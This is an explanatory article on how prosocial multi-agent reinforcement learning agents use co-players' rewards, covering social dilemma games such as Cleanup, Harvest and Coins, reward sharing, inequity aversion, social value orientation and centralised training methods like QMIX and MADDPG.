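# Access to other agents' rewards in prosocial multi-agent reinforcement learning

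## What does it mean for one agent to read another agent's reward?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After every step each agent receives a number, its reward, and over many episodes it learns to accumulate as much reward as it can. When the agents' interests partly conflict, this learning often leaves all of them worse off than they need be. Researchers have therefore built prosocial agents, whose learning also depends on how their co-players (the other agents in the environment) fare. Many of these agents measure how a co-player fares directly, by reading its reward.

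*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies cooperation in Cleanup, a grid game in which agents walk around a field and eat apples. If a co-player in view steps onto an apple, an agent can see the apple vanish. A method with reward access also gives the agent, or the algorithm that trains it, the reward the co-player got for the apple, which in Cleanup is 1. The paper's agents received more than this, because each could observe, at every step, a smoothed running total of every player's recent rewards, even for players outside the window of the map it could see.

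### Markov games, policies and critics

The usual model of such a situation is the Markov game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At step t all agents act at once. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and agent i receives the reward r_i^t = R_i(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the state and a_t is the list of all agents' actions. The reward function R_i takes the whole state and all the actions as input, including things that agent i may not be able to see. In most of the games below, an agent gets only an observation, such as the part of the grid around it, so the game is partially observable.

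An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observation into a probability for each action. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode, with later ones discounted: r_i^0 + γr_i^1 + γ²r_i^2 and so on. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from the current situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if the results are better than the critic predicted, and less likely if they are worse.

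A selfish learner runs this procedure only on its own reward and treats its co-players as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) make this assumption explicit in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, where each learner treats the other as part of a changing environment.

An agent's learning algorithm may have access to other agents' rewards during training even if the agent has no such access in deployment. During training, the policy's parameters change, and the algorithm can use any information the designer provides. In deployment, the parameters are fixed and the policy typically acts on its own observations, perhaps among agents it has never met. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses this division. Its agent can practise the game as much as it likes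 beforehand, then plays it once with an unknown partner. Designers can also pool all agents' information during training and still produce policies that act separately, which is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games with unfamiliar co-players, allows algorithms of this type as well as ones that are decentralised throughout. Calling an agent "decentralised" therefore does not show whether its training algorithm had access to its co-players' rewards.

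### Why selfish learners defect

The smallest example of the trouble is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and Leibo and colleagues give it these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the co-player cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. Defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever p is. A selfish learner that tries both actions will keep shifting towards defection, and so will its co-player. They end up earning 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

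Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (4 instead of 3), and fear is the loss from being exploited (0 instead of 1). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, but a social dilemma needs only one. Mutual cooperation must also give a higher reward than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited.

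Repeating the game can in principle sustain cooperation, since players who remember the last round can reward cooperation with cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee that learners will cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that constant mutual defection remains as stable as it was without memory, and that learning can favor it over cooperation even in the simplest repeated version.

The outcome changes if each player learns from the sum of both payoffs, which is how Lerer and Peysakhovich train their cooperative policies. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2. Cooperation is now better by 2 in either case, so the same learning procedure that led to payoffs of 1 each leads to 3 each. Only the number that each learner tries to increase has changed, and calculating it requires the co-player's payoff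 as well as the learner's own.

### Four games

Cooperating is a single action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the games researchers mostly use to test prosocial agents, an agent has to learn to cooperate over hundreds of steps. Leibo and colleagues named such games sequential social dilemmas. Four of them recur in the literature on reward access.

In Cleanup, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in a body of water away from the apple field and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past that level, so some agent must clean before any can eat. Cleaning earns no reward. An agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent does this, no apples grow.

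In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples uneaten, rather than by doing work as in Cleanup. Apples are again worth 1, and they regrow faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. If agents strip a patch completely, it never grows back. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a recent set of fast implementations of these games, found that a single defector in the open version of Harvest is enough to severely harm everyone, because it tends to take the last apple of a patch. Many versions of Harvest also let agents fine one another with a beam, and the fines can be large. In the version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the shooter loses 1 and the target loses 50.

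Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a game in which each of two players has their own colour of coin. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, and if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint total when its owner takes it and subtracts 1 when the other player does. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half the coins go to the wrong player and each player's expected reward is 0. The player taking a coin gets 1 whatever its colour, and the loss of 2 appears only in the other player's reward. Coins is probably the clearest case of a harm that a selfish learner cannot directly detect.

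The last of the four, Escape Room, comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. An agent that leaves through a door earns 10, but the door opens only if a set number of other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1. With two agents, one at the lever and one at the door, the best joint result is 9. The version that Mohamed and colleagues use needs three of five agents at the lever, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with two agents at 10 and three at −1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, selfish learners didn't reach the best result. They either stayed where they started or went to a door that nobody had opened, and since fruitless moves also lost 1, the group ended below zero.

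Guo and colleagues trained the same algorithm first on each agent's own reward and then on a common reward, in which every agent receives the group's total. Their results show how much worse agents do in the other three games when they learn selfishly.

| Game | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 970 |
| Harvest (open) | 67 | 420 |
| Coins | 39 | 164 |

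These gaps are very large, but giving agents more of the others' reward is not always better. In Cleanup, agents that learned from a mixture of their own and others' rewards scored 1,780, well above agents that learned from the common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out one's own contribution from a group total. Selfish learners also do less badly in some versions of the game than in others. On the small Cleanup maps used by Yang and colleagues, they learned to clean but then wasted much of the benefit by competing for the apples.

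### Four things an agent might know about a co-player

"Knowing how another agent is doing" can mean having any of at least four different pieces of knowledge, and methods that look alike often assume different ones.

- Its actions: the co-player fired its cleaning beam, or stepped forward.
- Its visible outcomes: the waste in front of it disappeared, or the apple did.
- Its reward function: the rule that an apple is worth 1 to this co-player and that cleaning is worth nothing.
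- Its realised rewards: the actual numbers it received, say 0, 0, 1, 0.

An agent's actions don't always reveal their outcomes, because actions can fail. Yang and colleagues tested their trained agents against a scripted co-player that fired the cleaning beam and always missed. An observer who saw only its actions would count it as a hard worker. Agents can also get different rewards from the same outcome. In an experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, an apple is worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest, so an observer can't tell how much reward an agent received just from seeing it eat an apple.

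An agent that knows a co-player's reward function can sometimes work out the co-player's realised rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always can, because a player who knows the payoff table and sees the other's move can look up the other's payoff. This is perhaps why the distinction between reward functions and realised rewards gets little attention in the classical theory. The method fails on a large map, where an agent that knows what apples are worth still can't count the ones a co-player ate out of sight. Realised rewards show how well a co-player has done wherever it was, but not what caused the reward or what another action would have earned.

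From here on, "reward access" means only the fourth item. An agent that observes all its co-players' actions and guesses their rewards does not have it. Mohamed and colleagues make the same distinction. During training, their agents receive all of their co-players' observations and actions, but not the co-players' rewards.

In a simulator, every agent's realised reward is readily available. The program must compute these rewards at every step for the agents to learn, and passing the full list to each agent takes little extra work. Outside a simulator, such a list may not exist. A company that trains and runs a fleet of robots can share rewards among them, but if another manufacturer's car computes a reward at all, that reward stays inside its own software. Mohamed and colleagues observe that makers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their objectives to one another, and Du and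 colleagues describe a family of learning problems in which each agent's reward function may be confidential. The objection also applies to training, as Yang and colleagues doubt that self-interested parties would agree to train their agents centrally on a global reward.

Even so, the fully decentralised version of Yang and colleagues' method, in which agents learn to give one another incentives for useful behaviour, uses the co-players' individual rewards. They argue that any setting where agents can sensibly do this must already let them observe or estimate those rewards, since a rational agent needs them to give incentives. This seems to show that the agent giving the incentive would want the information, but not that the recipient would reveal it. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful. They argue in *Fairness over Equality* that most existing fairness-based methods assume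 continuous access to information about the other agents, which is often unavailable in realistic conditions, for instance once training is over.

Mohamed and colleagues borrow from psychology a distinction between estimating how someone else is doing and caring about it, which is another reason to separate access to another agent's reward from what an agent does with it. Training on a common reward supplies both the estimate and the caring, so the gap between 0 and 970 in Cleanup cannot show how much of the improvement depended on exact readings of the co-players' rewards and how much would have remained with rough estimates. The effect of reward access on cooperation depends on the formula that uses the rewards and where they enter the algorithm, and it is a separate question from what agents lose when each has only its own reward.

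## How do prosocial agents use other agents' rewards?

Most prosocial agents learn from a number that the training program calculates from the agent's own reward and its co-players' rewards. The simplest method adds the rewards together. Two other methods, both drawn from research on people, subtract a penalty from the agent's own reward. Inequity aversion penalises differences between the agent's reward and each co-player's. Social value orientation (SVO) penalises any departure from a chosen ratio between the agent's reward and its co-players' average reward.

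### Adding rewards together

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players learn to cooperate if each learns from the sum of their payoffs. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked what a designer can achieve by changing only one of the agents. They used the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. In their version, a forager always gets 1, two hunters get 2 each, and a player who hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which they varied. Hunting together is stable even for selfish players, since neither gains by switching to foraging, but foraging together is also stable.

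Suppose hunting alone gives a reward of −2, and let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner hunts. The expected reward is then 2p − 2(1 − p) for hunting and 1 for foraging, so hunting is better only if p is above 0.75. If two learners both start with p below 0.75, they will both forage, and each will lower its estimate further after seeing the other forage.

A prosocial agent learns from a weighted mixture of the two rewards:

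U_i = (1 − c)R_i + cR_j

R_i is the agent's own reward, R_j is its partner's, and c is its level of prosociality. (The paper writes c as α, but α has another meaning below.) At c = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. With c at 0.5, hunting together still counts as 2 and foraging together as 1. If only one of them hunts, the outcome counts as −0.5, the average of −2 and 1, whether the agent is the one hunting or the one foraging. Hunting is now better whenever p is above 0.375. Foraging is no longer safe for the prosocial agent, because if its partner hunts alone, half of the partner's loss counts as its own.

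Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version of this. The range of starting beliefs from which learning leads to joint hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. Once c exceeds some threshold, joint hunting is the only outcome learning converges to, even if the other player is selfish. That threshold is 1 for the payoffs above, so an agent that weighs both rewards equally makes a joint hunt more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A designer who cares only about one agent's long-run reward may therefore do best to train it partly on its partner's reward.

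In their experiments with this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Results varied more in games on a 5 × 5 grid. In one of these, picking a young plant gives a reward of 1 to the picker, while picking a mature plant gives 2 to each agent. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game because once that agent waited for plants to mature, its partner could easily learn to wait too. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moves towards the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent tends to meet the stag alone and learns to keep away from it, even if the agent is prosocial.

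One prosocial agent also had less influence in some groups of five, and it changed little when all five played with one another. But when four agents each played only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five would hunt. In a game whose result depended on the player who made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

With more than two agents, the designer also has to choose between the sum and the average of everyone's rewards. In a large group, the agent's own reward has little weight in the sum, so Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed the agent's reward with the group average instead. They list several drawbacks of prosocial training. A partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, selfish play earns more if the partner isn't adaptive enough to learn to hunt the stag. Co-players' rewards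 also vary for reasons that have little to do with the agent's actions, which may slow its learning.

Guo and colleagues give a version for any number of agents, called reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among its n − 1 co-players, so agent i learns from

U_i = s·r_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (sum of co-players' rewards)

The ratio in each setting is the weight on a co-player's reward divided by the weight on the agent's own, from 0 for a selfish learner to 1 for a common reward. In the seven-agent Cleanup experiments, a ratio of 0.5 means that each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each co-player.

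The amount of sharing that agents needed varied greatly between games. In Coins, a ratio of 0.5 gave a return of 162, about as much as the common reward. In the open version of Harvest, a ratio of 0.25 gave 70, barely more than selfish learners earn, while 0.75 gave 393. Agents in Cleanup did well with much less sharing, as a ratio of 0.25 gave 1,260, more than the common reward did. Agents needed the most sharing in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away. Returns there rose from 342 at a ratio of 0.75 to 505 with a common reward, so even a little extra weight on an agent's own reward lowered returns.

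### Inequity aversion

Adding rewards treats a point earned by a rich agent like a point earned by a poor one. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a different model in 1999, which helps explain why most people in laboratory experiments give part of a sum of money to an anonymous stranger. In their model, each of N players gets a payoff r and values the outcome as

U_i = r_i − (α_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

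Both sums run over the other players j, and max(…, 0) keeps only the positive differences. The first sum measures how far player i is behind the others, and the second measures how far it is ahead. α sets the aversion to being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the aversion to being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

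#### The reward trace

This formula assumes a single round in which all agents receive their rewards at once. In a Markov game, agents earn rewards at different steps, so comparing rewards step by step can penalize inequality that evens out over time. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples, one apple per step. Their totals end up equal, but at every step one receives 1 and the other 0. With α at 5, the waiting agent loses five times the reward for an apple.

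Hughes and colleagues therefore compare reward traces. An agent's trace is a running sum of its recent rewards that fades over time:

e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

γ is the discount factor and λ is another setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent eats it, 0.9 a step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. The traces of the two agents taking turns settle at about 5.3 and 4.7. The gap of about half an apple is small compared with what each agent has recently earned.

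The reward that an inequity-averse agent learns from is

u_i = r_i − (α_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The method uses traces only for the comparison and leaves the agent's own reward unsmoothed. The traces matter most in games where the harm from selfish behaviour comes late. In Cleanup, an agent that never cleans has a higher trace than the cleaners for many steps, so it receives the penalty long before the apples stop growing, while it can still go and clean. Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to this timing, because the benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalty.

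#### Five agents

Suppose five agents have traces of 10, 8, 6, 0 and 0, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Each agent at 0 is behind three others by 10, 8 and 6, a total of 24, so its social term is −(5/4) × 24 = −30. The agent at 10 is ahead of the others by 2, 4, 10 and 10, a total of 26, so its social term is −(0.05/4) × 26 = −0.325.

A penalty of 30 per step is 30 times the value of an apple, which explains why such agents punish others. Both games here have the fining beam, which takes 50 from its target and 1 from the shooter. Losing that 1 is the only effect on a selfish shooter's reward. If an agent at 0 fines the agent at 10, the target's trace drops to −40 and the shooter's to −1, ignoring the fading. The shooter is now behind only three agents, by 9, 7 and 1. Its total for the step, including the 1 lost by firing and a small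 penalty for being ahead of its target, is about −22.7 instead of −30. Firing therefore raises the shooter's total by about 7.3, although it gains no apples.

The penalty on the leader is much smaller, but it adds up over time. If the agent at 10 eats another apple, it gains 1 and its penalty grows by 0.05. This extra penalty recurs at every later step, shrinking as the trace fades. If the agent stays ahead, the total is 0.05/(1 − γλ), which is 0.5 if γλ is 0.9 and 2.5 if γλ is 0.98. Whether another apple is worth eating therefore depends on both β and how slowly the trace fades.

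#### Envy and guilt in two games

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Selfish agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead helped greatly. When all five agents had this aversion, the group found solutions in which two agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Aversion to being behind did not have this benefit in Cleanup.

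In Harvest, by contrast, aversion to being ahead brought a small improvement, and aversion to being behind brought a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined those who took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. The group lost a large part of its gains to these fines.

Hughes and colleagues explain the contrast partly by how easily an agent can reduce the penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its lead by cleaning, because its co-players then have more apples to eat. In Harvest, it would have to leave the right apples alone, and its lead depends on a constantly changing arrangement of apples. But an agent in Harvest is fined just when it overeats, while a fine in Cleanup doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

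Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let a defector earn D in the short run and a cooperator C, with D larger, and let x of N agents cooperate. The group's average payoff is then D − (D − C)x/N. Guilt penalizes the defector's lead over this average with strength k, which reduces its payoff to D − k(D − C)x/N. This is below C only if kx is greater than N. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation once there are several cooperators, but it can't start cooperation from a single one. They say early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup and mostly defectors in Harvest. This fits the results and their finding that most of the group must have the aversion for it to work. They describe agents with guilt as "quite exploitable".

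Aversion to being behind can also make agents destructive, which Harvest's sustainability results don't show. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's uneaten apples. Agents averse to being behind pressed it, while selfish agents didn't because they gained nothing from it. The penalty for being behind shrinks whether the agent gains or the others lose, so the formula rewards destruction that narrows the gap.

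### Social value orientation

In social psychology, SVO describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a formula for learning agents. They express the division of rewards as an angle,

θ_i = arctan(average reward of co-players / own reward)

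and train the agent on

U_i = r_i − w·|θ_target − θ_i|

where w sets the strength of the penalty. An angle of 45° means that the agent earns exactly as much as its co-players do on average. The angle is 0° if the co-players earn nothing and 90° if the agent earns nothing while the others earn something. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time in the same way as Hughes and colleagues before calculating the angle.

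In the example, one agent has a trace of 10 and the others average 3.5. That agent's angle is arctan(0.35), about 19.3°, which is 25.7° below a 45° target. An agent with a trace of 0 has an angle of 90°, which is 45° above the target. The table lists the numbers for every agent, along with the group total, which each agent would receive under a common reward.

| Trace | Group total | Inequity aversion (α = 5, β = 0.05) | Gap to a 45° target | Gap to a 90° target |
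|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | −0.325 | 25.7° | 70.7° |
| 8 | 24 | −2.725 | 18.4° | 63.4° |
| 6 | 24 | −7.65 | 8.1° | 53.1° |
| 0 | 24 | −30 | 45° | 0° |
| 0 | 24 | −30 | 45° | 0° |

Inequity aversion compares the agent with each co-player in turn, while SVO uses only their average. An agent with a reward of 5 whose co-players have 10, 10, 0 and 0 meets a 45° target exactly, but with the settings above, inequity aversion would still subtract 12.6 from its reward. The SVO penalty is bounded, because the gap between the target and actual angles can't exceed 90° as long as rewards aren't negative. Doubling all five traces, as a change of units might, would double the inequity penalties but leave the angles unchanged. Differences in scale between agents' rewards would still affect the angles.

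In this formula, an agent with a target of 0° is penalised whenever its co-players earn anything, so unlike an ordinary selfish agent, it gains if they earn less. This is perhaps why, in Guo and colleagues' experiments, SVO agents with a 0° target earned 12 in Coins, while ordinary selfish learners earned 39. In Mushrooms, where some foods benefit only the other agents, the SVO agents earned 6 and the selfish learners 232.

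*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used another formula under the same name: own reward × cos θ + co-players' average reward × sin θ. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, and at 45° both terms have equal weight. This is a mixed return whose weights are set by an angle, and at angles between 0° and 90° it never rewards an agent for reducing what others earn. Results for "SVO agents" therefore depend on which of the two formulas the researchers used.

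#### Populations of thirty

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations, all agents had the same target. In the mixed populations, targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. Equality in the table runs from 0, if one agent gets everything, to 1, if all get the same.

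| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

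In Cleanup, agents that aimed for an equal division, a 45° target, earned almost nothing, probably because agents that earn equally little already meet the target and so have little incentive to clean. Populations with a 90° target earned much more, but most of the reward went to a few agents that specialised in eating the apples while the rest worked for the others. The last column of the five-agent table shows how this can happen, since the agents at 0 meet the 90° target perfectly and the agent at 10 is furthest from it.

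Mixed populations with a mean of 75° did best in Cleanup, with a return of 1,938.5 and an equality of 0.87. In HarvestPatch they earned less than the pure altruists, but their rewards were much more equal. McKee and colleagues attribute this to the variety of targets, which they say keeps agents from settling into fixed roles. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the high return there may be due as much to the mean as to the mixture. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at a mean of 45°, where the mixed populations earned 6.3 against 1.1 in Cleanup and 764 against 666 in HarvestPatch. These differences are small compared with the variation between populations.

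Because the total return can be high even when returns are very unequal, McKee and colleagues also used the median return to estimate how general the agents' policies were. An agent that meets a new random group in each episode can't rely on particular co-players to do the work, and a high median means that the typical agent does well under these conditions. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones across all the targets they tried. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. All the co-players came from the agent's own population, so these results don't show how well the agents would do with co-players from other populations.

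Madhushani and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained agents with varied SVO targets, froze their policies and then trained a selfish learner to do well against them. They tested this learner with unfamiliar co-players and compared it with a selfish learner that had trained against selfish agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learner trained with varied agents scored slightly higher in a Stag Hunt game (0.876 against 0.856), but lower in a Prisoner's Dilemma game (0.738 against 0.777) and in Chicken (0.696 against 0.745), where the worst outcome is for both players to defect. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the SVO agents either always cooperated or always defected, and since defecting is the best reply to both, the learner always defected. Variety among training partners seems to help only when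 the best reply depends on the partner.

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison of SVO targets in their own fast version of Cleanup. Agents earned returns of 0.02 with a target of 0°, 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. This confirms that agents need a strongly altruistic target in Cleanup under McKee and colleagues' formula. The experiment didn't test the benefit of mixing targets, since all agents in a group had the same one. Altruism had a drawback in the open version of Harvest, where agents with a 90° target left apples uneaten for one another and earned 255, compared with 420 for agents trained on the common reward.

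### The lazy agent problem

A designer who wants a high collective return could train every agent on it. The main objection is the lazy agent problem, which *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes in teams that learn from one joint reward. In the paper's example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one is already the better scorer, the team does worse whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. When Sunehag and colleagues trained two agents as one central learner, one agent became active and the other idle.

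Agents that learn separately from a joint reward have a related problem. An agent's reward may rise because a teammate it can't see did something useful, and the learning algorithm then reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward. The problem gets worse as the team grows, because a smaller share of the reward depends on what any one agent does.

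Under a common reward, a "lazy" agent stays idle because the reward carries too little information about its own actions. In the five-agent example, every agent receives 24, whether it gathered 10 or nothing. Despite the name, the agent has no motive to leave the work to others, since it gains as much from a co-player's apple as from its own.

Guo and colleagues' results in Cleanup also support this, as agents did much better at a ratio of 0.5 than with a common reward. If the seven agents' rewards varied equally and independently, an agent's own reward would account for one seventh of the variation in the common reward, but two fifths of the variation in the reward it learns from at a ratio of 0.5. The stronger signal probably helps agents learn to gather apples more than it helps them learn to clean, because cleaning earns the cleaner nothing directly. Guo and colleagues also trained their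 main agents with a single shared network, which Sunehag and colleagues recommend as a protection against idle agents. The lower returns with a common reward are therefore perhaps better evidence of confusing rewards than of idleness.

Sunehag and colleagues' own remedy, value decomposition, keeps the joint reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its actions from what it has observed, and training adjusts the networks so that their estimates add up to the team's expected return. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own network. Guo and colleagues found that value decomposition beat selfish training in several games, including Coins and Harvest, but not in Cleanup. They suggest that a simple sum can't represent the more complicated ways agents' actions depend on one another.

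Inequity aversion and SVO address the problem by keeping the agent's own reward at full weight. An agent that gathers an apple gets a clear signal, and two agents that do different things usually learn from different rewards. This helps, but it doesn't stop agents from taking fixed roles. McKee and colleagues describe a variant of the lazy agent problem in groups whose members all have the same social term. Some agents stop pursuing their own reward and do the prosocial work whoever their co-players are, so they don't learn a policy that works in any group. The main example is the altruistic populations, which had equality scores of 0.29 and 0.41. Mixed targets reduced the problem in their experiments, but the designer then also has to choose the mixture.

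Hughes and colleagues also object that agents trained on a group reward overfit to the co-players they learned with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, later tested trained agents among unfamiliar co-players and found that agents trained to maximise the collective reward were often less robust than agents trained on their own reward. Inequity-averse agents aren't clearly more robust, because others can easily exploit those that dislike being ahead.

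Hughes and colleagues also point out that the collective reward may be unavailable for privacy reasons. This objection applies more strongly to their own method, inequity aversion. An agent trained on the collective reward needs only one number for the whole group, and an SVO agent needs its own reward and the average of its co-players' rewards. An inequity-averse agent needs each co-player's reward separately, because its penalty depends on how far each one is above or below its own.

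## At which points of an algorithm do other agents' rewards enter?

Reward sharing, inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO) all use co-players' rewards at the same point, when the training program calculates the reward that an agent learns from. Other algorithms use co-players' rewards to choose between equilibria, to predict how a co-player will learn, to test whether a co-player is cooperating, or to tune the agents from outside. Some algorithms that train all agents together don't use co-players' rewards at all. Where the rewards enter determines who needs access to them and when, and therefore what fails if that access is lost.

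### The training reward and the policy's inputs

The learning algorithm treats the output of a prosocial design as an ordinary reward. Hughes and colleagues, for example, use the inequity-averse reward in A3C's update in place of the game's own reward. Without the other agents' rewards, the program can't calculate the social term, and an agent that trains without that term is a selfish learner.

The policy doesn't have to receive the co-players' rewards for this to work, and it is unclear whether Hughes and colleagues' policies did. They define the policy as a function of the agent's own observation, which consists of 15 × 15 × 3 numbers describing the part of the map around it. But they also write that they let agents observe every player's smoothed reward at every step. The program may have used these smoothed rewards only to calculate the penalty, or the neural network may also have received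 them as input. The supplement to their preprint doesn't describe the network's inputs.

A later experiment suggests, though only indirectly, that the traces were inputs. Yang and colleagues, including Hughes, trained inequity-averse agents in Cleanup for comparison with their own method. Each agent received a list of all agents' smoothed rewards as an extra observation, which entered its network after the layers that process the image. The traces would also be useful as inputs, because an agent that dislikes being behind has to decide whom to fine, and its view of the map doesn't show how much each co-player has recently earned. Without them, its critic would have to predict penalties whose cause may lie outside that view.

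If only the training program used the traces, the policy can act without them after training, but if the network takes them as inputs, something has to supply them whenever the agent acts.

### Critics and value networks

It may seem obvious that centralised training uses every agent's reward. Two well-known algorithms show that this depends on the design.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, assume that all agents share one reward function. Like Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition, QMIX gives each agent its own value network. A further network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's return. Training adjusts all the networks together to bring this estimate closer to

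r + γ × (highest estimated team value in the next state)

where r is the team's reward. Instead of simply adding the agents' values, QMIX can combine them in more complicated ways that depend on the full state of the game. The one restriction is that the team estimate may never fall when a single agent's value rises. As a result, if each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, the team also gets the combination that the mixing network rates highest. QMIX can't exactly represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step.

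Individual agents in QMIX don't have to read any rewards, but the mixing network needs the team reward to learn. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the method, compares this network to a manager who receives a few action values from the agents and sends back corrections. In a game like Cleanup, where each agent has its own reward, someone would have to read all the rewards and add them up to get a team reward, so QMIX could not learn if the agents kept their rewards private.

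Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, take a different approach with their algorithm MADDPG. Each agent has its own critic, which takes all agents' observations and actions as input. The target for agent i's critic is

r_i + γQ_i(next observations, next actions of all agents)

and the only reward in it is r_i, the agent's own. The program stores every agent's reward in a shared memory of past steps, but agent i's update doesn't use the others. Deleting them from its copy of the memory would change nothing in what it learns.

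The critic needs the co-players' actions because their policies change during training. If an agent sees only its own action, the same action may bring different results as training proceeds. If the critic also sees the other agents' actions, a given combination of actions has the same effect whatever policies produced it. Lowe and colleagues show that, in a simple game where agents have to match one another's actions, if a learner ignores the others' actions, the chance that a single sample moves its policy in the right direction halves with each extra agent. The program also needs the co-players' next actions to calculate the critic's target, and it can predict these with models fitted to their past behaviour.

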